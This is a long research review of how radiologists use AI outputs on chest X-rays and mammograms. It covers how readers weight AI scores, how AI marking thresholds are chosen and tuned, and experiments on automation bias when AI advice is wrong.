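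The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 under each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The second and third versions show how the same reader's opinion of the same case changed.

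The reference standard came from five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York, who read every case with its clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The main analysis covered two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

On these findings, the AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's score and a radiologist's unaided rating reached 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's output moved the radiologists' probabilities closer to the AI's, reducing the average gap by 18%.

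Yet the readers did not become more accurate on average. The researchers measured error as the distance between the probability a reader reported and the panel's verdict, scored as 0 or 1. The average error was 0.226 with the X-ray alone, and adding the AI changed it by 0.003, a difference well within chance variation. Giving readers the clinical history reduced the error by 4%. Reading with AI took about 4% longer.

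Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's score made radiologists more accurate when it put the probability of a finding below 20%, but less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. It also made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure, and less accurate when they had been confident that a finding was absent. This second comparison deserves some caution, because a reader who happens to rate a case near zero would probably rate it a little higher on another look, even without AI. The comparison by AI score doesn't have that problem, since the AI's score for a case never changes.

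### The weights readers used

The researchers estimated b and d from 11,420 pairs of unaided and aided assessments. A version of the model in which readers ignore the overlap fitted much better than one in which they allow for it, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight that an independent source would deserve, and they didn't adjust for its overlap with what they had already seen.

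Under these weights, a reader who starts at 20% and sees a score with a likelihood ratio of 8 has new log odds of 0.26 × 2.08 + 0.88 × (−1.39) = −0.68, or a probability of about 34%. If the AI added nothing new, that is too high, because the reader should have stayed at 20%. If the AI's true added ratio was 4, it is too low, because the correct answer is 50%. It is about right only if the added ratio was 2. A reader with fixed weights can't get all of these cases right, so simply raising or lowering trust in the AI won't solve the problem.

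The same reasoning explains why middling scores did harm. Few patients had either finding, so a score of 30% or 40% looks like evidence of disease when taken alone. Radiologists raised their probability estimates after seeing such scores, but an ideal reader who had already taken the X-ray into account would have lowered them on average.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting the assessments according to what ignoring the overlap should do to them:

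| Predicted effect of ignoring overlap | Share of assessments | Observed change in error with AI | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no overshoot | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possible overshoot | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Error fell and rose where the theory predicted it would. The sorting depends partly on the unaided ratings, so chance variation in those ratings may have exaggerated the contrast. But a model with under-weighting alone predicts lower error in all three groups, so it doesn't account for the rise.

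The evidence that readers ignore overlap is stronger than the evidence for the exact weights. Radiologists' stated probabilities are not always accurate, and when the researchers corrected them to match how often the finding was actually present, the estimates became b = 0.60 and d = 0.64. The version that ignores overlap still fitted best, but readers now gave the AI almost as much weight as their own opinion. With those weights, a reader at a corrected 20% would report 59% after the same AI score, not 34%. Some of the apparent neglect of the AI may therefore come from how radiologists use a probability scale.

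Kong and colleagues found a similarly low weight in a very different task. They analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older chatbots, and estimated that these people gave the AI's information 0.285 of its ideal weight. Giving it the ideal weight would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points with the stronger chatbot and by almost nothing with the weaker one.

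Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment under-weighted the AI's assessments more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because they distrusted the AI. If the same is true of radiologists, evidence about their own mistakes may help them more than evidence that the AI is accurate.

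### When the AI gives a verdict instead of a probability

To use a log-odds rule, a reader must know how strong the evidence is, but many AI tools show only a mark or a flag. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to such output. They showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Participants then received an AI prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of first and second answers.

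People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident opinion, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. The log-odds rule predicts smaller changes near 0% and 100% than in the middle, so it fitted less well than two alternatives. One of them assumes that people move part of the way to the closest belief consistent with the AI's verdict. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a person is over 21 and hears "More likely Over 21" would move some way towards 50%, while someone already at 70% would not move.

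The participants were members of the public judging faces, so the result doesn't show that the model is wrong for radiologists who see probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula on their own data and found that it gave nearly the same decisions. But applying b = 0.26 to a tool that only draws boxes would be unwise. If readers of medical images behave like these participants, a prompt will most affect readers who were sure that nothing was there.

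### Dividing the cases

If readers combine evidence badly, it may be better not to show them the AI's output on every case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for airspace opacity, which uses the AI's score to send each case to the AI alone, an unaided radiologist or an aided one. They assumed each reading by a radiologist costs $10 and inferred from the radiologists' decisions that a false positive is about half as bad as a miss.

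The best policy rarely assigned cases to radiologists who could see the AI's output. For very low scores, the AI alone was more accurate than a radiologist who could see its output. For middling scores, radiologists working without the AI were more accurate than both the AI alone and radiologists who could see its output. If a miss cost less than about $100, the AI decided almost every case. If a miss was costly enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases and read most of those without AI. The most accurate way of dividing cases between the AI and radiologists made fewer costly errors than having an unaided radiologist read every case, and it saved $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

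Ideal readers, by contrast, would use the AI's output in most cases once a miss cost far more than $100. At $10,000 per miss, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because the reader would only have agreed with it. The result therefore reflects how these radiologists used this AI, and better training or a better display could change it.

The calculation also treats one finding at a time, while a real X-ray may show several, and it assumes that radiologists would read the cases sent to them as they did in the experiment. A radiologist who knows that the AI has handled the easy cases may lower their threshold for the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found in their fact-checking experiment that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show people its prediction on the others, although showing it brought almost no benefit. Both experiments support dividing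 the work by some fixed rule, and they differ only on whether to hide the AI's output in the cases that people decide.

### An academic AI and a panel of experts

CheXpert dates from 2019 and produced only a list of probabilities. A commercial product that is more accurate, or that points to the suspicious area, might give readers more new information. It might also repeat more of what they already know, so its effect on readers needs its own test.

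The AI's ranking also depends on the reference standard. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so "accurate" here means agreeing with five experts who looked at the same image. By that standard, the AI ranked at the 78th percentile. When the researchers instead scored each radiologist and the AI against the average opinion of the other participants who had seen the clinical history, the AI ranked at the 43rd percentile. The claim that it outperformed most radiologists therefore depends on trusting the panel more than the participants.

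The lack of a clear benefit depends less on the choice of reference standard. Seeing the AI increased error by 0.008 when error was measured against the other participants' opinions, and reduced it by 0.006 when error was measured against the panel's average probability without rounding it to yes or no. All of these effects are small next to an average error of about 0.2, and none is close to the improvement an ideal reader would have made.

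### Which readers gain

On the two main findings, 48% of radiologists improved with AI. It would be useful to know in advance which radiologists will benefit, and an obvious guess is that inexperienced readers gain most.

Yu and colleagues tested that guess in 2024 with data from 140 of the same radiologists, covering 15 findings. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI all failed to predict who would gain. Unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict it either, and radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it. The AI's accuracy on each case mattered more, and it helped more when its score was closer to the reference standard.

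The earlier impression that weak readers gain most from AI may partly come from regression to the mean. A radiologist who misjudges a case by bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI. If researchers use the same reading to measure both skill and improvement, unlucky readers appear both less skilled and more helped by AI. Yu and colleagues found a strong association between low skill and improvement with AI when they measured both on the same cases, but it disappeared when they used separate cases.

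Experience might make little difference to how much a reader gains from AI, because two effects could cancel out. An experienced reader may make fewer errors for the AI to correct, but may also be better at judging when to accept its corrections.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found some support for this idea among all 227 radiologists. He measured accuracy as how often their yes-or-no answers agreed with the panel, and also measured how closely their average confidence matched their accuracy. Agreement rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. This result was slightly more favourable than that of the main analysis, which covered only two findings and scored probabilities. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, those one standard deviation less accurate than average gained 0.69 percentage points more with AI. Among equally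 accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was one standard deviation better matched gained 0.49 points more.

The pattern is plausible but not well established. Two other ways of measuring confidence gave weaker associations that could be due to chance, and so did an analysis of 140 radiologists. The effects are also too small to justify using them to decide who should get AI.

### Telling readers how they and the AI perform

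If overconfidence is part of the problem, showing readers their own results might help. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* with eight radiologists reading prostate MRI. In the first study, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients, 23 of whom had clinically significant cancer. For each patient, the radiologists first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's yes-or-no prediction and any area it had outlined, and then gave a final answer.

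| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided radiologists | 78.3% | 56.5% | 0.674 |
| Aided radiologists | 80.4% | 59.9% | 0.701 |
| AI alone | 82.6% | 63.5% | 0.730 |

Each AUC here is the average of sensitivity and specificity at one operating point. Sensitivity and specificity both rose with AI, which suggests that more changed than the readers' threshold.

The radiologists disagreed with the AI on about 23 of the 75 patients and switched to its answer for fewer than five. They were right 78% of the time when they switched, but only 44% of the time when they kept their own answer. The AI was right in 60% of all the disagreements, so the radiologists would have done better by switching every time.

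At least 30 days later, the same radiologists saw a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with its help. They had to answer a question about the figures before going on. They then read the cases of 100 patients, half of them from the first study, this time with the AI's prediction visible from the start.

Showing radiologists the performance figures made little difference. Their agreement with the AI's prediction rose from 75.5% in the first study to 78.4% in the second. On the 50 repeated patients, the aided AUC was 0.711 in the first study and 0.708 in the second, while the AI alone scored 0.763. When radiologists overruled the AI in the second study, they were right only 35% of the time. Their average rating of the AI's accuracy was 2.4 out of 5 after the first study and 2.1 after the second, so they still did not think it was good after seeing the figures.

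The study had only eight radiologists, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also changed both the feedback and when the AI's answer appeared, so it can't isolate the effect of either. The feedback gave only overall totals, so a radiologist could learn that the AI was right more often but not which of its answers to accept. Comments after the study described specific weaknesses, such as poor performance in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate.

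Using an AI for longer may change readers' behaviour more than reading one page of statistics. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive flags for pulmonary embolism, but by the second year they rejected 12%. These figures measure agreement, so we can't tell from them whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had stopped questioning it.

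## How the AI's threshold changes what the reader sees and decides

The AI's threshold turns a continuous score into a flag or no flag, and the radiologist then has to infer what that result means for the patient. The number of flags the radiologist should reject depends partly on how readily the software raises them.

### The value of a mark and of its absence

Suppose an AI's scores follow the equal-variance model with d′ = 2, which gives it an AUC of 0.92. It analyses 10,000 screening examinations, 100 of them with cancer. The table compares two thresholds.

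| | AI threshold 1.0 | AI threshold 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked | 84 | 50 |
| Healthy cases marked | about 1,570 | about 225 |
| Chance of cancer if marked | 5% | 18% |
| Cancers left unmarked | 16 | 50 |
| Chance of cancer if unmarked | 0.2% (1 in 530) | 0.5% (1 in 190) |
| Likelihood ratio of a mark | 5.3 | 22 |
| Likelihood ratio of no mark | 0.19 | 0.51 |

At the lower threshold, a mark is fairly weak evidence and its absence is strongly reassuring. At the higher threshold, a mark is strong evidence, but its absence only halves the odds of cancer.

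The AI's threshold can change whether a rational reader should recall a patient the AI hasn't marked. Suppose the reader recalls anyone whose chance of cancer is at least 2%, and puts one patient's chance at 5% before seeing the AI's output. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, a mark raises the chance to 22% at the lower threshold and 54% at the higher one, so the reader should recall the patient either way. Without a mark, the chance falls to 1.0% at the lower threshold but only to 2.6% at the higher one, so the reader should recall the patient only at the higher threshold.

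In effect, the AI gives the reader two thresholds instead of one, a lower one for marked patients and a higher one for unmarked patients. With the AI threshold at 1.0, an initial suspicion of 0.4% is enough to justify recalling a marked patient, compared with 9.8% for an unmarked patient. With the AI threshold at 2.0, the figures are 0.09% and 3.8%. Readers and AI usually rely on some of the same evidence, which makes marks and their absence less informative and moves all four figures closer to 2%.

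Radiologists find this kind of inference hard, even when they are given all the numbers. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) asked 28 radiologists to estimate the chance that an unseen mammogram showed cancer. The screen gave the prevalence of cancer, the sensitivity and false-positive rate of the computer-aided detection (CAD) software, and the software's result for that mammogram. The radiologists' estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high.

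Prevalence was either 0.5% or 5%. If the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a positive result means a 9% chance of cancer at the lower prevalence and a 50% chance at the higher. Yet prevalence had no statistically reliable effect on the radiologists' estimates of that chance. They also gave estimates above zero after negative results from software with 100% sensitivity, even though such a result rules cancer out. The task was artificial, since radiologists normally see the image, and only three of the 28 specialised in mammography. The results still suggest that readers won't work out for themselves how likely cancer is when the software marks a case.

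### What is lost when a score becomes a mark

A mark treats every score above the threshold alike. Here are the same 10,000 examinations, sorted by the AI's score:

| AI score | Cancers | Healthy cases | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 2 | 4,950 | 0.05% |
| 0 to 1 | 14 | 3,379 | 0.4% |
| 1 to 2 | 34 | 1,345 | 2.5% |
| 2 to 3 | 34 | 212 | 14% |
| 3 or more | 16 | 13 | 54% |

With a threshold of 1.0, the last three groups get the same mark. In this model, a score of x has a likelihood ratio of exp(2x − 2), so a case scoring exactly 1.0 has a ratio of 1 and is no more likely to be cancer than the average examination. A case scoring 3.0 gets the same mark, although its chance of cancer is 36%. A threshold of 2.0 hides differences among unmarked cases. A case scoring 1.9 gets no mark, although its chance of cancer is almost 6%, higher than that of the average case marked at the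 1.0 threshold.

The next table shows how much this matters for an ideal reader who has an unaided d′ of 1.5 and whose evidence doesn't overlap with the AI's.

| What the reader sees | AUC | Sensitivity at 95% specificity | Sensitivity at 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.86 | 44% | 29% |
| Marks at threshold 2.0 | 0.92 | 68% | 56% |
| Marks at threshold 1.0 | 0.94 | 72% | 54% |
| The full score | 0.96 | 80% | 67% |

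Showing readers the AI's marks brings most of the possible benefit, but showing the full score is better at every specificity. Which of the two marking thresholds is better depends on how strict the reader is. Readers find more cancers with the lower threshold at a specificity of 95%, and slightly more with the higher one at 98%.

A richer display helps real readers only if they use it well. In laboratory experiments, non-experts searching artificial images generally did better with a graded signal than with an on-or-off one. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's full probabilities and did not become more accurate on average.

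Several designs fall between a bare mark and a raw score, such as a small number of risk categories. Transpara, a mammography AI, grades examinations from 1 to 10, and users can choose the cut-off. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a systematic review, found sensitivities of 0.83 to 0.92 at a cut-off of 7 and 0.77 to 0.88 at a cut-off of 9. Categories lose little information if there are enough of them. In the example above, five groups separate a 2.5% chance of cancer from a 54% chance.

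In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008), the software drew larger prompts on findings it rated more likely to be malignant. Readers recalled cases with larger prompts more often, but this is weak evidence that size influenced them, because the larger prompts would also tend to fall on findings that looked more suspicious.

Software can also show its rating only when the reader requests it. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation on which readers clicked on a suspicious spot to see whether the software had rated it. Nine readers, five of them not radiologists, read 120 cases, including 40 cancers missed at the original screening. Their mean sensitivity rose from 25.1% unaided to 34.8% with the software. The study didn't compare ratings on request with ordinary marks, so it doesn't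 show which works better.

The score a reader sees may also depend on the AI's threshold. In the clinician experiment reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), the researchers set each threshold so that the AI called as many patients positive as had the diagnosis. They then rescaled scores below the threshold to 0–50 and those above it to 51–100. If the threshold were 0.2, a raw score of 0.6 would appear as about 75. This makes it obvious whether the AI called the patient positive, but a clinician could easily mistake the number for a 75% probability.

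### The wording of a verdict

Readers may respond differently to two messages that carry the same information. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 non-experts searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which had a cancer pasted in. A warning appeared beside 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so 18% of the warnings were correct, the same share as for marks in the example at threshold 2.0.

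One group saw "Cancer Present" on flagged images and no message on the others. A second group saw "Cancer Likely" instead of "Cancer Present". Two more groups saw a message on every image, with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on the unflagged ones. The software had analysed every image, so no message meant the same as "Cancer Absent". Yet participants missed more cancers when every image carried a message.

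The group that saw only "Cancer Present" missed the fewest cancers overall and raised no more false alarms than the others. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that format in clinics, but the evidence for the format is weak. A different group of 36 to 39 people used each format, and the "Cancer Likely" group missed more cancers with the warning than without it, which the researchers couldn't explain. "Cancer Present" is also a poor description of a warning that is wrong four times out of five. The experiment gives stronger support for not printing "Cancer Absent" on unflagged images.

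### A stricter first look

In second reading, radiologists make a first decision before they see the AI's output. *Implications of unchanged detection criteria with CAD as second reader of mammograms* (Bornefalk, 2006) uses decision theory to show that, under very general conditions, they should be stricter in this first decision than they would be if no AI reading followed.

The reason is that a cancer passed over at the first look now has a second chance. Suppose a reader is unsure whether to recall a patient and will do so later if the AI marks the case. If the patient has cancer, recalling her straight away helps only if the AI would have left the cancer unmarked. If she is healthy, recalling her straight away does extra harm only if the AI would have left the case unmarked, but that is true of most healthy cases. When the AI's evidence is independent of the reader's, the slope at the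 reader's best operating point is therefore multiplied by:

AI specificity / (1 − AI sensitivity)

In the example, this factor is 5.3 at an AI threshold of 1.0 and 1.95 at 2.0. A reader with d′ = 1.5 should therefore raise the first threshold by 1.1 standard deviations in the first case and 0.45 in the second. An AI that marks more cases leaves fewer cancers unmarked, which justifies a higher threshold on the first look.

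Bornefalk fitted a model to a prospective study of 12,860 women whose radiologists used such software. A stricter first threshold could have reduced callbacks for masses by an estimated 15%, with a relative loss of sensitivity of about 1.5%. For microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that can indicate cancer, the figures were 7% and 0.2%. Bornefalk warns that these results should be interpreted primarily qualitatively.

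If readers keep their old threshold and also recall other patients the software flags, the recall rate must rise. Early experience fits this. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study by Freer and Ulissey in which the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7% after the software was introduced.

There are good reasons not to follow the advice mechanically. The second chance only helps if the reader accepts the right marks, and the same review cites a finding that radiologists rejected 97.4% of marks. The review also notes that radiologists must not disregard a suspicious finding because the software left it unmarked. A reader who adopts a stricter first threshold comes close to doing that before seeing the marks, and this would do the most harm where the AI and the reader tend to miss the same cancers.

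### Experiments that changed the AI's settings

The direct way to study the threshold is to show the same readers different settings. *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng et al., 2001) did this with seven radiologists and 120 cases, 85 of which had masses or clusters of microcalcifications. Each radiologist read the cases without prompts and under four conditions that combined prompts on 90% or 50% of the abnormalities with 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image.

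Prompts with 90% sensitivity and 0.5 false prompts per image improved radiologists' performance, but performance fell as the prompts became less accurate. False prompts mattered more for masses, while missing prompts mattered more for microcalcifications. Less accurate prompting also made radiologists miss more abnormalities in places without a prompt.

This experiment only partly tests the effect of the threshold. An AI with 50% sensitivity and 2 false prompts is much worse on both measures than one with 90% sensitivity and 0.5 false prompts. Changing the threshold of a single AI would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, giving settings more like 90% sensitivity with 2 false prompts and 50% with 0.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence that bad prompts do harm than that any particular threshold is best.

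Twenty-five years later, Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, varied the threshold of one AI for chest radiographs. Six radiologists read images from 375 patients in two sessions at least a month apart. In each session they read unaided and then with the AI, using a low threshold in one session and a high one in the other. The results for lung opacities (nodules, masses and consolidations) were:

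| | Low AI threshold (0.10) | High AI threshold (0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, sensitivity | 97.1% | 92.8% |
| AI alone, specificity | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| Readers' sensitivity, unaided → aided | 88.7% → 92.0% | 87.9% → 91.1% |
| Readers' specificity, unaided → aided | 54.8% → 52.3% | 59.1% → 57.3% |

When readers saw the AI's marks, their specificity fell by 2.5 points with the low threshold and 1.8 with the high one, and their sensitivity rose by 3.2 points with both. The paper concludes that the high threshold gave readers better specificity, 57.3% against 52.3%, without a significant loss of sensitivity, but most of that five-point gap was there before the readers saw any marks. Seeing many false marks early in a session may have made readers more suspicious in later unaided readings, but the study can't separate that effect from ordinary variation between sessions.

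The results for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, show how large that variation can be. The AI found all 29 cases at both thresholds and raised five false alarms at one threshold and four at the other, so the readers had almost the same help in both sessions. Yet their sensitivity rose by about 1 percentage point in one session and 7 in the other.

If the threshold had a real effect on opacities, the display may have kept it small. The AI coloured each finding by its confidence, so lowering the threshold mainly added marks in low-confidence colours, which readers had reason to discount. With plain boxes, the extra marks would have looked as serious as the rest.

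An AI's threshold can also shift the reader's own threshold across a whole set of cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), radiologists read 758 mammography examinations both with and without an AI calibrated to match radiologists in ordinary screening. Half the cases were cancers. With the AI, sensitivity after double reading and discussion fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The radiologists missed 39 cancers with the AI that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed.

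Without AI, these readers had called far more cases positive than the original screening radiologists, whose sensitivity was 61% and specificity 98%. With AI, they called fewer cases positive, which brought them part of the way back towards the radiologists' threshold. They probably also became better at telling cancers from healthy cases, since d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 under the equal-variance model. In this set, where half the cases are cancers, they avoided 71 false positives but missed 23 more cancers, a ratio of about three to one. In screening at a prevalence of 1%, the same change in rates would avoid about 300 false positives for each additional cancer missed.

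### Default thresholds and local tuning

Developers often choose a threshold by maximising the Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects this and argues that a decision threshold should rest on medical grounds. For example, doctors who act once the probability of disease reaches 5% accept up to 19 false positives for each true positive.

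The Youden index does not depend on such values. Maximizing it always gives the point where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, which for the AI in the example is a threshold of 1.0. At a prevalence of 1%, a case that just reaches this threshold has a 1% chance of cancer, so using the threshold means accepting 99 additional false marks to mark one additional cancer. At a prevalence of 10%, it means accepting nine additional false marks.

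Ninety-nine false marks may be acceptable, because a false mark is less serious than an unnecessary biopsy. It takes some of the reader's time and may mislead them, so the threshold for marking can reasonably be looser than the threshold for recall. The 2008 film study used settings that produced about 2.5 false marks per examination. At one cancer in 100 examinations, that is at least 250 false marks for every cancer marked, so readers are right to reject nearly all the marks. An AI that acts as an independent reader needs a much stricter threshold, because its positive calls count as decisions.

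Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues compared a developer's default thresholds with ones tuned separately for inpatients and outpatients at a Munich university hospital in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025). They estimated sensitivity on 563 images chosen to include many cases of disease, and counted how often the AI would raise an alert on 15,786 routine images. They lowered the threshold until a further 1% gain in sensitivity would have increased alerts by more than 1%.

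For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the default threshold was 0.145, and the tuned thresholds were 0.033 for inpatients and 0.009 for outpatients. In 200 outpatients, lowering the threshold to 0.009 raised the AI's sensitivity from 46.8% to 87.2% and cut its specificity from 98.0% to 69.3%. The AI found 19 more effusions and raised 44 more false alerts. For nodules in inpatients, the tuned threshold was higher than the default, and specificity rose from 68.3% to 82.0%. Sensitivity did not change, but only 11 of the 200 inpatients had nodules.

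These figures are a good reason to check default settings locally, but the tuning rule is less convincing. Prevalence cancels out of the rule, although Rudolph and colleagues present it as an improvement on the Youden index because it accounts for prevalence. The alert rate is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate. If sensitivity and the alert rate rise by the same amount, the false-positive rate must also rise by that amount, which is the Youden condition for any value of p. The results differed from the usual Youden thresholds because the alerts came from routine patients, whose images differ from those in the enriched set. For outpatient nodules, the rule gave a threshold at which the AI would flag 65.4% of all radiographs. The researchers describe their thresholds as an upper limit on how sensitive the AI should be, which is a safer way to use them.

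The best threshold can also depend on the patient's age. *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied software approved for adults to 7,357 radiographs of patients under 19. The standard threshold was a score of 15%. On the first 4,727 images, the thresholds chosen with the Youden index were 15% for nodules, 14% for consolidation, 11% for pneumothorax and 6% for pleural effusion. In children under two, the software found only half of the pneumothoraces at the standard threshold, but all of them at 3%.

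Sensitivity for pneumothorax in young children also improved on the 2,630 later images, which the researchers had kept separate. But the paper reports only two pneumothoraces missed at the standard threshold in each set, so the improvement depends on a few children. Any hospital that tunes a threshold for a small group will face this problem, because it will have few diseased cases to tune it on. Tomiyama and colleagues also note that regulators need evidence of how a device performs at fixed settings, which is difficult to provide when thresholds are freely adjustable.

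### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

Choosing a threshold on the same cases used to test the AI makes the AI look better than it is. In any sample, some diseased cases score slightly higher than usual by chance, and some healthy ones slightly lower. The cut-off that works best on that sample is partly fitted to these chance differences. The next group of patients will have different ones, so the same cut-off will usually work less well.

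*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) measured the effect by drawing many samples from a large database of questionnaire scores. When researchers picked the best cut-off in each sample of 100 people, they overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The error was 4.9 points with 200 people, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. Average errors in specificity stayed below 1 point. The errors may differ in size for imaging AI, but the mechanism is the same.

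The practice also occurs in research on mammography AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a meta-analysis, examined nine studies that reported enough data to calculate sensitivity and specificity. Two chose the threshold that maximised the Youden index on their own test data, three matched the AI's specificity to a human reader's, and four used the manufacturer's threshold or one built into the model. The combined sensitivity of 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4% therefore pools results from thresholds chosen in different ways.

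If researchers tune the AI's marking threshold on the same cases that the readers will assess, the marks will be unusually good, and aided readers will appear to gain more than they would with new patients. The AI's AUC doesn't have this bias because calculating it requires no choice of threshold. Researchers can avoid the bias in a reader study by fixing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it on another, as Tomiyama and colleagues did by setting theirs on 177 radiographs from a different hospital.

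## Automation bias: what happens when the AI is wrong

Whatever threshold an AI uses, it will leave some diseased cases unmarked and mark some healthy ones. Readers catch many of these errors. When they don't, they may make a mistake they would have avoided without the AI.

A reader who follows a false prompt, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the AI marked a harmless shadow, makes an error of commission. A reader who misses a cancer because the AI did not mark it makes an error of omission. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* describes the two errors by their outcome, as a normal mammogram diagnosed as cancer and a cancer diagnosed as normal. But readers make both mistakes without AI too. To measure what the AI adds, researchers have to subtract the same readers' unaided results on the same cases:

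- harm from omission = unaided sensitivity − aided sensitivity, among diseased cases the AI did not mark
- harm from commission = aided false-positive rate − unaided false-positive rate, among healthy cases the AI marked

Readers also change their minds between two readings of the same image for no particular reason, so a study has to count changes in both directions. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists missed 39 cancers with AI that they had caught without it. Counting only those would overstate the harm, because AI also led to 16 detections that the radiologists had missed on their own.

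The same paper separates two kinds of automation bias. In the first, the AI pulls the reader's threshold towards its own, so misses and false alarms move in opposite directions. In the second, the reader relies too heavily on the AI's wrong outputs, which increases mistakes of any sort. The paper suggests that screening programmes might deliberately use the first kind, for example to make different readers' thresholds more alike.

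### Wrong advice from a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear estimate. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), where higher categories mean greater suspicion of cancer. For each mammogram, they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. These categories were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

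| Readers | Number | Average experience with mammography | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow advice that was too high. They gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

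The study had no unaided readings, so each drop in the table combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. If the very experienced readers would have got 70% right on their own, right advice raised their accuracy by 12 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 25, which together make up the 37-point drop. A wrong category isn't always a clinical error, since categories 1 and 2 both mean that nothing looks suspicious. An AI that was wrong on 30% of cases would also be far worse than those in clinical use.

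The experiment shows that radiologists can follow bad advice even after a decade of practice. This is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that readers underweight AI scores, because a reader who gives the AI too little weight on average can still follow it when it is wrong. The problem is not limited to AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which incorrect advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

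A later simulation found a larger difference by level of training. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years made the correct management decision 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their last two years, who had completed a breast imaging rotation, were correct 90.7% and 89.3% of the time. The residents read reports rather than images, so the study tested how they weighed a number against a description. It also did not test them without AI estimates.

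### Cancers the AI did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared aided with unaided reading. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit software that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

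The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It failed to mark 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 healthy cases. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (10 cancers) unaided to 39% (between 5 and 6) with AI. On the 14 falsely marked healthy cases, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

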